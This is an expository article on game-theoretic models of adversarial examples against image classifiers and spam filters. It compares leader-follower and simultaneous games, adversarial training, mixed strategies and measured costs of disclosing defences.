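# Stackelberg and simultaneous games in adversarial deep learning: when an optimal robust classifier exists, and what it costs in accuracy

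## What are the classifier and the attacker playing for?

Adversarial deep learning studies neural networks that somebody is trying to fool. The network is usually a classifier, which takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A classifier that labels ordinary photographs correctly almost every time may still mislabel a copy that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice. A common illustration, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), shows a picture of a panda that the network labels "panda" next to a copy that looks identical but gets another label. Such a copy is called an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they showed that a tiny alteration could change a network's prediction almost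 at will. They also found that the same altered images often misled other networks with a different number of layers or different training data.

Whoever trains the network wants it to make few errors, while the attacker wants it to make many. Game theory is a natural tool here because it is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, remarked that training on adversarial examples could be seen as learning to play an adversarial game. Later authors treated training as an actual game and asked whether it has a solution. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, asked this about the kind of networks people train in practice, and most of the definitions below are theirs.

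### The network and the attack radius

Write an input as a list $x$ of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1. For a colour photograph these are the brightness values of each pixel in red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes on which much of this research runs its experiments, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so $n = 3{,}072$. The network passes $x$ through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and, in the common design known as ReLU, replaces every negative result with zero. Out of the last layer come $m$ scores, one per class, $\mathcal{C}_1(x), \dots, \mathcal{C}_m(x)$. These are the logits, and the highest one decides the label:

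$$\widehat{\mathcal{C}}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_{l}\, \mathcal{C}_l(x).$$

Once an engineer has chosen the number of layers, their widths and their connections, only the weights and constants remain to be chosen. These form a vector $\Theta$ with $K$ entries. A fixed structure is then the set of all networks $\mathcal{C}_\Theta$ that differ only in $\Theta$. $K is large even for a very small network. With 3,072 inputs, a single hidden layer of 100 units and ten outputs, $K$ is 308,310.

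The attack radius $\varepsilon$ limits how far the attacker may move an input. The maximum norm, written $\|\cdot\|_\infty$, measures a change by the largest change to any single entry, so the attacker may alter every number in the image, each by at most $\varepsilon$. The permitted inputs form a small cube around $x$, which Gao and colleagues write as $\mathbb{B}(x,\varepsilon)$. Image files normally store each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets each value move up or down by at most eight steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this radius in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and the experiments in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still use it.

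Changes of three per cent can matter because their effects add up across the image, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed with a single weighted sum. Suppose a unit computes $w \cdot x$, where $x$ has $n$ entries, and the attacker moves each entry by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. The sum then grows by $\varepsilon n$ times the average absolute weight. For a CIFAR-10 image at radius 8/255, $\varepsilon n$ is about 96, so thousands of individually invisible changes produce a large change in the sum. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why a classifier can label a grainy photograph correctly and fail on an adversarial one.

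The problem only makes sense if the attacker's changes have an upper limit. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniform grey, which no classifier could handle. The small cube is also a modest test, since a real attacker might rotate the picture or do something else entirely. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore describe resistance within such a limit as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

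### Three losses

A loss $\mathbf{L}(z,y)$ scores a vector of logits $z$ when the correct label is $y$, with low values for good answers. The obvious loss, 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, gives a training algorithm no direction in which to adjust $\Theta$, because a small change in $\Theta$ usually leaves every predicted label the same. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard solution of minimising a surrogate loss, a continuous function that replaces the error count. Gao and colleagues use three surrogate losses.

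$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{squared error:}\quad & \mathbf{L}_{\text{mse}}(z,y) = \|z - \mathbf{1}_y\|_2^2 \\
\text{cross-entropy:}\quad & \mathbf{L}_{\text{ce}}(z,y) = \ln\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m e^{z_i}\Big) - z_y \\
\text{margin loss:}\quad & \mathbf{L}_{\text{cw}}(z,y) = \max_{l \neq y} z_l - z_y
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_y$ is the vector with a 1 in place $y$ and zeros elsewhere, so the squared error measures how far the logits are from that target. Dividing each $e^{z_i}$ by their total turns the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy $\mathbf{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is $-\ln$ of the correct class's probability. The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced for building attacks, is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class.

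Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. For the logits $(2,1,0)$, the squared error is $(2-1)^2 + 1^2 + 0^2 = 2$, the cross-entropy is $\ln(e^2 + e + 1) - 2 \approx 0.41$, and the margin loss is $1 - 2 = -1$. Swapping the first two logits makes the network give the wrong label and raises all three losses.

| Logits | Label | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
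| (2, 1, 0) | right | 2 | 0.41 | −1 |
| (1, 2, 0) | wrong | 4 | 1.41 | 1 |

The losses agree on this pair, but only the margin loss shows by its sign whether the label is right. It is negative for a right label, positive for a wrong one and zero for a tie. The squared error has no such threshold. The logits $(5,0,0)$ give the right label by a wide margin, yet their squared error is 16, four times that of the wrong answer in the table. A cross-entropy below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees a right label, because the right class then has more than half the probability. Above that value, with three or more classes, the label may be right or wrong. In an example from Robey and colleagues, here with ten classes, the right class has probability 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the others have 0.10 each. The label is right and the cross-entropy is 2.21. If the right class instead has probability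 0.49 and a single wrong class has 0.51, the label is wrong, but the cross-entropy falls to 0.71.

### Accuracy and loss under attack

Suppose the labelled inputs $(x,y)$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Three quantities describe how well a network does on them; in the last, $\delta$ is a change that the attacker may make to $x$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{clean accuracy:}\quad & \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(\widehat{\mathcal{C}}_\Theta(x) = y\big) \\
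\text{adversarial accuracy:}\quad & \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(\widehat{\mathcal{C}}_\Theta(\overline{x}) = y \ \text{ for all } \overline{x} \in \mathbb{B}(x,\varepsilon)\big) \\
\text{adversarial loss:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{L}(\mathcal{C}_\Theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

An input counts toward adversarial accuracy only if the network correctly classifies every point in the cube. The cube includes the unaltered $x$, so adversarial accuracy can never exceed the same network's clean accuracy.

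Robustness is also hard to measure, because nobody can try every point of a cube in 3,072 dimensions. Published figures usually report how many inputs survive a particular attack, and a stronger attack may lower them. To make such figures comparable, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard around AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. One entry, a network with an add-on called MeanSparse, correctly classifies 75.28% of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack but 73.10% under the best attack known against it. This puts it behind the top entry, which has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack. Averages were lower in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which tested 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard at radius 8/255 and found 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% under AutoAttack. Rando and colleagues call the problem a "toy" one and still consider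 it largely unsolved.

Most of these models descend from a formula that Mądry and colleagues put at the centre of the field:

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{L}(\mathcal{C}_\Theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted change $\delta$ to each input that causes the largest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for parameters $\Theta$ that keep this worst-case loss small. Choosing $\Theta$ this way is called adversarial training, and it minimises the adversarial loss. Mądry and colleagues trace this min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose papers on the subject began in 1939. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under their hardest attack at radius 8/255. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy,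 since the same design reached 95.2% when trained only on unaltered images.

The formula appealed partly because a small adversarial loss guarantees something about every permitted attack, including attacks nobody has thought of. With cross-entropy, any input that the attacker can push to a wrong label contributes at least $\ln 2$ to the average loss, so the share of such inputs is at most the adversarial loss divided by $\ln 2$. An adversarial loss of 0.1 therefore means an adversarial accuracy of at least 85.6%. Above a loss of about 0.69, the bound guarantees nothing.

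Above that level, and for the margin loss at any level, adversarial loss and adversarial accuracy can rank two networks differently. The table shows this with four data points, listing the largest margin loss that the attacker can cause at each point for two imaginary networks.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Adversarial loss | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2 | 0.425 | 75% |
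| Network B | −3 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.25 | 50% |

Network B has a far lower adversarial loss than network A but misclassifies twice as many points under attack. Its lead of 3 at the first two points lowers its average loss by more than the additional error raises it, even though a lead of 0.1 would have been enough to classify those points correctly. Cross-entropy also ranks the two networks in the opposite order from accuracy. With two classes, it equals $\ln(1 + e^{t})$, where $t$ is the margin loss, and its average over the same four points is about 1.02 for A and 0.51 for B.

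The margin loss also depends on scale. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by ten makes every margin ten times larger but changes no labels, so an adversarial loss of −1.25 can become −12.5 without any gain in robustness. These comparisons involve only two networks picked for the purpose, whereas adversarial training looks for the lowest loss among all networks with a given structure. The main theorem of Gao and colleagues concerns whether the network with the lowest adversarial margin loss also has the highest adversarial accuracy.

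### The game

A game has players, a set of strategies for each, and payoffs. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single payoff function $\varphi$ describes both players' payoffs. Here whoever trains the network, called "the classifier" for short, tries to make $\varphi$ low, and the attacker tries to make it high.

The classifier's strategy is the parameter vector $\Theta$. Gao and colleagues keep each of its entries in a bounded interval, from $-E$ to $E$, which among other things limits the tenfold trick. For a finite data set $(x_1,y_1), \dots, (x_N,y_N)$ the attacker's strategy is one altered input for each labelled input, $A = (\overline{x}_1, \dots, \overline{x}_N)$, with every $\overline{x}_i$ inside $\mathbb{B}(x_i,\varepsilon)$. The payoff is the average loss on the altered data:

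$$\varphi(\Theta, A) = \frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_N}{N}, \qquad \text{where } \ell_i = \mathbf{L}(\mathcal{C}_\Theta(\overline{x}_i), y_i).$$

When the data come from a distribution instead, the attacker needs a rule that assigns a perturbation to every possible case. Gao and colleagues write this rule as $A(x)$, a function of the input alone. It is safer to read it as $A(x,y)$, because the most damaging perturbation also depends on the correct label. The two differ only if the same input can have more than one label.

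A single $\Theta$ or a single $A$ is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and the payoff is then the expected value of $\varphi$ when both players draw independently. A classifier with a mixed strategy is a randomised classifier, which draws one of several networks for each input. People seldom deploy networks this way, which is partly why Gao and colleagues object to earlier theories.

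A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In symbols, $(\Theta^*, A^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$\varphi(\Theta^*, A) \le \varphi(\Theta^*, A^*) \le \varphi(\Theta, A^*) \quad \text{for all } \Theta \text{ and } A.$$

The left inequality means that the attacker has no better attack against $\Theta^*$, and the right inequality means that the classifier has no better parameters against $A^*$. If we replace $\Theta$ and $A$ with distributions, the same inequalities define a mixed Nash equilibrium.

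Such a pair need not exist in pure strategies. Suppose there are one photograph, two networks and two perturbations, where the first network errs only on the first perturbation and the second network only on the second. The payoff is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For any pair of choices, one player gains by switching. The classifier switches networks if there is an error, and the attacker switches perturbations if there is none. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses between its two options with equal probability. The expected payoff is then 1/2, and neither player can improve on it alone.

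The Nash definition treats the players as choosing at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player is the leader and commits first; the other, the follower, learns the choice and replies. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment together with a best reply to it. With the classifier in the lead,

$$\Theta^* \in \operatorname{argmin}_{\Theta}\, \max_{A}\, \varphi(\Theta, A), \qquad A^* \in \operatorname{argmax}_{A}\, \varphi(\Theta^*, A).$$

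If several replies are equally good for the follower, the leader's loss is the same whichever one the follower picks, because the game is zero-sum. The order of moves, however, can change the outcome. In the example with two networks, a classifier that must reveal one network first is certain to make an error.

Each term of the payoff contains only its own $\overline{x}_i$, so the attacker can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. Hence $\max_A \varphi(\Theta, A)$ is the adversarial loss on the data set, and the leader's problem is the min-max formula for adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

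### Two questions

Gao and colleagues take two questions from the earlier literature. The first is whether there is a classifier with optimal robustness against any attack. Within a fixed structure, this asks for a $\Theta^*$ whose worst case is no worse than that of any other $\Theta$:

$$\max_A \varphi(\Theta^*, A) \le \max_A \varphi(\Theta, A) \quad \text{for all } \Theta.$$

The existence of such a $\Theta^*$ is not obvious, because among infinitely many networks there might always be a slightly better one. The question also has no definite meaning until we specify the payoff. The most robust network is the one with the lowest adversarial loss if $\varphi$ is a surrogate loss, and the one with the highest adversarial accuracy if $\varphi$ counts errors. The four data points give reason to distinguish these two criteria.

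The second question is whether there is an optimal set of adversarial examples for a whole class of classifiers, which the attacker could prepare without knowing which network it will be used against. "Optimal" can mean two things here. In the stronger sense, one attack $A^*$ does at least as much damage as any other attack to every network in the class, so $\varphi(\Theta, A^*) \ge \varphi(\Theta, A)$ for every $\Theta$ and every $A$. In the weaker sense, $A^*$ is the attack $A$ that maximizes $\min_\Theta \varphi(\Theta, A)$, the damage that remains after the classifier has adapted to the attack. Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that images altered to fool one network often fool another. This makes it plausible that an attack can do well against many networks, but it falls well short of showing that one attack is best against all of them.

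## What changes when the classifier moves first?

An engineer must fix an image classifier's parameters $\Theta$ before deploying it. The network then stays the same from one picture to the next, so an attacker has time to study it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of $\Theta$, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, and changes the pixels in a direction that raises the loss. The engineer has in effect committed to a strategy, and the attacker responds to it.

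The attacker can respond to the classifier even without a copy of its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker only submits images and reads the answers of a network that is already in place. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, therefore model both black-box attacks and white-box attacks, where the attacker has the parameters, as Stackelberg games in which the defender leads. They consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because the owners guard the parameters closely, and they think that limiting the number of queries can stop most black-box attacks. If so, the classifier-led game overstates what a typical attacker knows. This assumption is safe for the defender, because an attacker who knows less cannot cause a larger average loss within the same attack radius.

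When the classifier leads, the lowest loss it can secure is

$$V_{\text{C}} = \min_{\Theta}\, \max_{A}\, \varphi(\Theta, A),$$

which is the min-max formula of adversarial training. Gao and colleagues prove that some $\Theta$ attains this minimum when the parameters are bounded and the loss is continuous. An engineer who uses adversarial training is thus already preparing for an attacker who will see the finished network.

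### An attack prepared in advance

The opposite order also has a practical counterpart. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) describes a "NoBox" setting, in which the attacker can neither see the target's parameters nor submit trial pictures to it. The attacker has the pictures to alter and some data similar to the target's training data, and knows a class of networks that includes the target. The class may be a single design or a family of designs. The attacker can train a stand-in from the class, but the altered pictures have to work against whichever member turns out to be the target.

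Bose and colleagues train two networks against each other. The first, the generator, takes a picture, its correct label and some random numbers, and produces an altered picture within the attack radius. The second is the stand-in classifier, which learns to label the altered pictures correctly while the generator learns to make that harder. If we leave out the random numbers for the moment, the attacker is solving

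$$V_{\text{A}} = \max_{A}\, \min_{\Theta}\, \varphi(\Theta, A).$$

The real target does not adapt in this way because its training is over. The inner minimisation gives the attacker a guarantee. If the network that best withstands an attack has an average loss of $V_{\text{A}}$, every other network in the class has at least that average loss under the same attack.

That guarantee can be too cautious. Most targets were trained on ordinary pictures, so a stand-in trained only on altered ones is a poor model of them. Bose and colleagues therefore add a second term to the payoff, which pushes the stand-in towards labelling unaltered pictures correctly as well, and they report that the most effective attacks need it. In tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their attacks achieved an average relative improvement over earlier methods of 29.9% against undefended networks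 and 47.2% against robust ones.

### Two networks and one photograph

The earlier example with one photograph and two networks is small enough to compare simultaneous play with both sequential games. These are the classifier's losses:

| | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the classifier moves first and commits to a single network, the attacker picks the perturbation that fools it, and the loss is 1. If the attacker moves first and commits to a single perturbation, the classifier picks the network that perturbation doesn't fool, and the loss is 0. If they move simultaneously, each side does best to choose by coin toss, and the expected loss is 1/2.

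Both players would rather go second. In a zero-sum game their interests are opposed, so seeing the leader's choice can only help the follower. The economic model that gave Stackelberg games their name is different. There, a firm profits by committing to a large output before its rival decides, because the rival then prefers to produce less.

The example also shows that an attack prepared in advance may guarantee little. Both perturbations are optimal for an attacker who leads, because each guarantees zero damage and no available attack guarantees more. Yet neither fools both networks. Gao and colleagues show that the attacker-led game has an equilibrium for a finite data set and networks with a fixed structure. They describe the resulting attack as the best adversary for all networks in the class and answer yes to their second question. That answer holds only in the weaker sense of "optimal",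 since a different attack may do much more damage to a particular network.

### The ordering of the three values

The ranking in the two-network example holds generally. Let $(\widetilde\Theta, \widetilde A)$ be a mixed Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game and $V_{\text{M}}$ its expected payoff. Gao and colleagues show that such an equilibrium exists for a finite data set, and that

$$V_{\text{C}} \ \ge\ V_{\text{M}} \ \ge\ V_{\text{A}}.$$

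The proof uses only the definitions. Let $\Theta_1$ be the best network for a classifier that leads. No attack can push its loss above $V_{\text{C}}$, so a randomly chosen attack cannot push its average loss above $V_{\text{C}}$, and therefore $\varphi(\Theta_1, \widetilde A) \le V_{\text{C}}$. The classifier could also play $\Theta_1$ against $\widetilde A$ in the simultaneous game. Because $\widetilde\Theta$ is an equilibrium strategy, switching to $\Theta_1$ would not lower the loss, so $V_{\text{M}} \le \varphi(\Theta_1, \widetilde A)$. Together, these inequalities give $V_{\text{M}} \le V_{\text{C}}$, the left half of the ordering.

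For the right half, let $A_2$ be the best attack for an attacker who leads. Every network suffers a loss of at least $V_{\text{A}}$ from it, and so does a randomly chosen network on average. The attacker would not have gained by switching from $\widetilde A$ to $A_2$. Put together, the argument reads

$$V_{\text{A}} \ \le\ \varphi(\widetilde\Theta, A_2) \ \le\ V_{\text{M}} \ \le\ \varphi(\Theta_1, \widetilde A) \ \le\ V_{\text{C}}.$$

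Gao and colleagues add a small matrix to show that both inequalities can be strict. With its rows as networks, its columns as attacks and their parameter $a$ set to 0.5, the payoffs are:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Network 2 | −1 | 0 |

Payoffs can be negative because the margin loss is negative whenever the label is right. If the classifier leads, its loss is 0 with either network, because the attacker can always reply with the attack that produces a 0. If the attacker leads, attack 1 yields $-1$ and attack 2 yields $-1/2$, so attack 2 is better and $V_{\text{A}} = -1/2$.

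In simultaneous play, suppose the classifier uses network 1 with probability $p$. The expected loss is then $-(1-p)$ under attack 1 and $-0.5p$ under attack 2. The classifier minimizes the larger of the two by making them equal, which gives $p = 2/3$ and a loss of −1/3 under either attack. By the same reasoning, the attacker uses attack 1 with probability 1/3, and both networks then have an expected loss of −1/3. The value of the game is therefore 0 when the classifier moves first, −1/3 when play is simultaneous, and −1/2 when the attacker moves first.

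In some games all three coincide. Bose and colleagues give an example with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a linear classifier that computes a single score $w \cdot x$ and predicts its sign. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-y\, w\cdot x})$. Within the attack radius the worst change to $x$ lowers $y\, w \cdot x$ by $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. A classifier that leads should therefore choose

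$$w^* \in \operatorname{argmin}_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\big(1 + e^{-y\, w\cdot x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)\big],$$

and the attacker replies by adding $-y\,\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w^*)$ to every input. Now fix this attack and let the classifier choose again. If no entry of $w^*$ is zero, $w^*$ is still the best choice. Neither player would change anything after seeing what the other did, so it makes no difference who went first. The argument depends on the loss being convex in $w$, which fails for the parameters of a deep network.

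### What hidden randomisation is worth

When the classifier moves first in the two-network example, it does badly because it must commit to one network. Suppose instead that it commits to choosing between the networks by tossing a coin for each picture, and that the attacker must submit the altered picture before the toss. Knowing about the coin doesn't help the attacker, so the expected loss is 1/2, the same as in simultaneous play.

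This is an instance of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games with finitely many strategies. Irving Glicksberg later extended it to continuous games such as this one. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over network parameters and $Q$ one over attacks. Then

$$\min_{P}\, \max_{A}\ \mathbb{E}_{\Theta \sim P}\,\varphi(\Theta, A) \ =\ V_{\text{M}} \ =\ \max_{Q}\, \min_{\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{A \sim Q}\,\varphi(\Theta, A).$$

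When the classifier leads, it chooses a network at random, and the attacker learns the probabilities but not which network will be drawn. When the attacker leads, it randomises its attack on the same terms. The game has the same value in both cases, so the order of moves no longer matters once the leader can randomise and keep the draw secret.

The difference $V_{\text{C}} - V_{\text{M}}$ is therefore the classifier's gain from hidden randomisation. It is 1/2 in the two-network example and 1/3 in the matrix game, measured in the units of the payoff. If the payoff counts errors, a difference of 1/2 means half of all inputs, but we can infer little about accuracy from a difference of 1/3 in margin loss.

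The attacker also gains from randomising, by $V_{\text{M}} - V_{\text{A}}$. In the NoBox setting, the best single attack $A_2$ is therefore optimal only among deterministic attacks, although Gao and colleagues say it is clearly the optimal attack. The generator of Bose and colleagues takes random numbers as part of its input, so the attacker in their game commits to a distribution. In the matrix game, the best single attack guarantees −1/2, whereas the mixture with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 guarantees −1/3, which is better for the attacker.

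All of this requires the draw to stay hidden until the follower has moved. If the attacker sees which network the classifier has drawn, the expected loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Theta \sim P}\big[\max_{A}\, \varphi(\Theta, A)\big] \ \ge\ V_{\text{C}},$$

because every term in the average is at least $V_{\text{C}}$. Randomising has then gained nothing. Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. Suppose the attacker in the two-network example may resubmit the photograph as often as necessary, and the classifier tosses a new coin each time. The chance of at least one error in $k$ attempts is $1 - 2^{-k}$, or about 97% after five. The value 1/2 describes a system that looks at each picture once, such as a gate that admits or refuses a visitor for good. It would be misleading for a website that lets anybody try again.

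Gao and colleagues raise objections to mixed strategies, but they end by calling for practical ways to use them in deep learning, because mixed strategies can achieve more than pure ones when the structure is fixed.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Well before deep learning, researchers had to decide who moves first, mostly when they modelled spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game in which each player has a separate payoff. The spammer's payoff rises when a message gets through and falls with every change made to it. The filter's owner loses a little when spam gets through and much more when the filter blocks a legitimate email.

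Gao and colleagues classify the spam-filtering game of Dalvi and colleagues as simultaneous. This fits the formal definition, which uses the Nash equilibrium, but not what Dalvi and colleagues computed. They judged Nash equilibria generally intractable for this problem and worked out a sequence of moves instead. A filter first learns from unaltered email, without accounting for the spammer's response. The spammer then finds the lowest-cost changes that get each message past this filter. Finally, the filter's owner designs the best reply to those changes, with the advantage of moving last.

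Their tests used a collection with 481 spam messages. With the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate email, the original filter missed 94 of them before any tampering. When a spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. The filter designed to account for these additions missed 93.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides continue for more rounds. When the spammer could only add words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The filter stopped treating certain words as innocent once it had learnt from spam that contained them. The spammer then dropped those words, and the filter began to treat them as innocent again. The players in the two-network example cycle in the same way if they take turns to switch.

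In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) had the filter move first because a spammer can experiment with a filter before sending the real messages. In their view, playing a Nash equilibrium is safe for the filter only if the spammer plays it too, there is only one equilibrium, and the spammer knows nothing about the filter. They also rejected models in which the spammer moves first, because a spammer who revealed future messages would leave the filter's designer with an ordinary training problem and would hardly be an adversary.

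Their objections would be weaker in a zero-sum game, where the classifier's equilibrium mixture limits the expected loss to $V_{\text{M}}$ however the opponent plays. But Brückner and Scheffer did not want a zero-sum game. A fraudster seeking the largest profit is not trying to make the filter as inaccurate as possible, and a filter built for the worst case may guard against attacks that no fraudster would attempt.

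Separate payoffs make the Stackelberg equilibrium slightly harder to define, because ties between the follower's replies now matter to the leader. Two replies may suit the spammer equally well while one of them costs the filter far more. Brückner and Scheffer assume the worse one. If $w$ stands for the filter's parameters, $R(w)$ for the set of the spammer's best replies and $\theta(w, D)$ for the filter's cost when the spammer turns the data into $D$, the filter should choose

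$$w^* \in \operatorname{argmin}_{w}\ \max_{D \in R(w)}\ \theta(w, D).$$

The experiments compared several kinds of email filter, trained on 400 emails at a time and tested on later emails from four collections. A Stackelberg filter in which the sender had a separate loss was significantly better than a standard filter with no model of the opponent in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Against a filter based on simultaneous play, it was significantly better in 16 comparisons and worse in 14. Against a Stackelberg filter in which the sender's loss was the negative of the filter's, it was better in 48 and worse in 9. The models differ in other ways, but in these tests the payoffs seem to have mattered more than the order of moves.

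The order of play remained an open question. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, returned to simultaneous play, noting that email providers and credit card companies do not disclose their defences in full. For adversarial examples, the survey *SoK* (2024) credits Gilmer and colleagues with asking who moves first and whether play repeats, and considers these questions key to a practical understanding of the problem.

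Some work on neural networks has the attacker move first. In *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries* (Chivukula, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the attacker alters the data, and the network then retrains on it. The game also penalizes the attacker for the alterations, so it is not zero-sum either. This order suits the attacks the paper studies, which target training data and so happen before the final network exists. It would be an odd way to model an attack on a network already in use.

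### Measuring the cost of disclosure

Fenaux and colleagues estimated how much a defender loses in practice by moving first when it discloses only whether its network has any defence against adversarial examples. Their attackers cannot see or query the target, so they design each perturbation on a stand-in network and hope that it also fools the target. Both sides therefore in effect choose at the same time. The defender chooses between an ordinary network and a defended one, most often one trained to resist attacks, and the attacker makes the same choice for the stand-in.

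The study covers nine attacks and 181 networks, with an attack radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. On average the attacks did more damage when the stand-in was of the same kind as the target. The payoff is the percentage of altered pictures that the target gets wrong. For VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks, Fenaux and colleagues measured the following:

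| Network deployed | CIFAR-10, undefended stand-in | CIFAR-10, defended stand-in | ImageNet, undefended stand-in | ImageNet, defended stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.55 | 29.82 | 58.16 | 34.84 |
| Defended | 15.68 | 29.47 | 30.01 | 36.41 |

On CIFAR-10 the defender should always deploy a defended network. The attacker's best reply is to use a defended stand-in, and the defended network still does slightly better against it than the undefended one. These choices form a pure Nash equilibrium with an error rate of 29.47%, and the defender loses nothing by announcing its choice.

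On ImageNet, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the attacker uses a defended stand-in, an undefended network has a lower error rate than a defended one (34.84% against 36.41%), partly because it makes fewer errors on unaltered pictures (24.22% against 28.34%). But if the defender switches to an undefended network, the attacker gains by switching to an undefended stand-in. In the mixed equilibrium, the defender uses an undefended network 21.53% of the time, and the error rate is 36.07%.

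A defender who has to announce one kind of network in advance should choose a defended one, and the error rate then rises from 36.07% to 36.41%. Fenaux and colleagues do not consider an attacker who leads, but we can work out the result from their figures. The attacker would choose a defended stand-in, the defender would reply with an undefended network, and the error rate would be 34.84%. These three error rates satisfy the inequality.

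The defender loses 0.34 percentage points from the announcement, or 17 of the 5,000 test images. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, the announcement made a difference in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose among the nine attacks, the difference on ImageNet shrank to 0.18 points, with the defender using an undefended network 11.73% of the time. There was no difference on CIFAR-10.

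Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security, but in their model the harm comes from requiring the leader to commit to one kind of network. By the minimax theorem, a defender could publish the 21.53% share and still hold the error rate at 36.07%, provided nobody outside learned which kind of network would handle the next picture.

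## When does the simultaneous game have an equilibrium?

The ImageNet game of Fenaux and colleagues, in which each player had only two options, had an equilibrium in mixed strategies but none in pure ones. With neural networks, both players have infinitely many options, so a player may have no best choice. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on which strategies the players may use and on whether the attacker's payoff includes a penalty for attacking.

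### When attacking has a price

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study inputs with two possible labels, $+1$ and $-1$. Their classifier $h$ may be the sign of any continuous function, which allows far more than the networks of one fixed structure. The attacker knows each input's label and may move the input by at most $\varepsilon$, here in ordinary Euclidean distance. Pinot and colleagues then charge the attacker for its work:

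$$\varphi_\lambda(h, A) = \mathbb{P}\big(h(\overline{x}) \neq y\big) - \lambda\,\Omega(A), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

Here $\overline{x}$ is the altered input, and $\Omega(A)$ is either the share of inputs that the attacker moves or the average distance it moves them. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on $\Omega(A)$. Pinot and colleagues have in mind an attacker who wants to save computing time or avoid detection.

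They prove that the game has no pure Nash equilibrium under either penalty. To see why, take any classifier $h$ and the best attack on it. The attacker gains nothing by moving an input that $h$ already gets wrong, or one too far from the boundary between the two labels to cross it. Since moving an input is penalized, the attacker moves only correctly labelled inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary.

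The best attack moves every $+1$ input out of the strip of width $\varepsilon$ on the $+1$ side of the boundary. The $-1$ inputs in the strip stay there, because $h$ already misclassifies them. The strip then contains only $-1$ inputs, all of which $h$ labels $+1$, so the classifier gains by relabelling the strip. Therefore no classifier $h$ is a best reply to the best attack on it.

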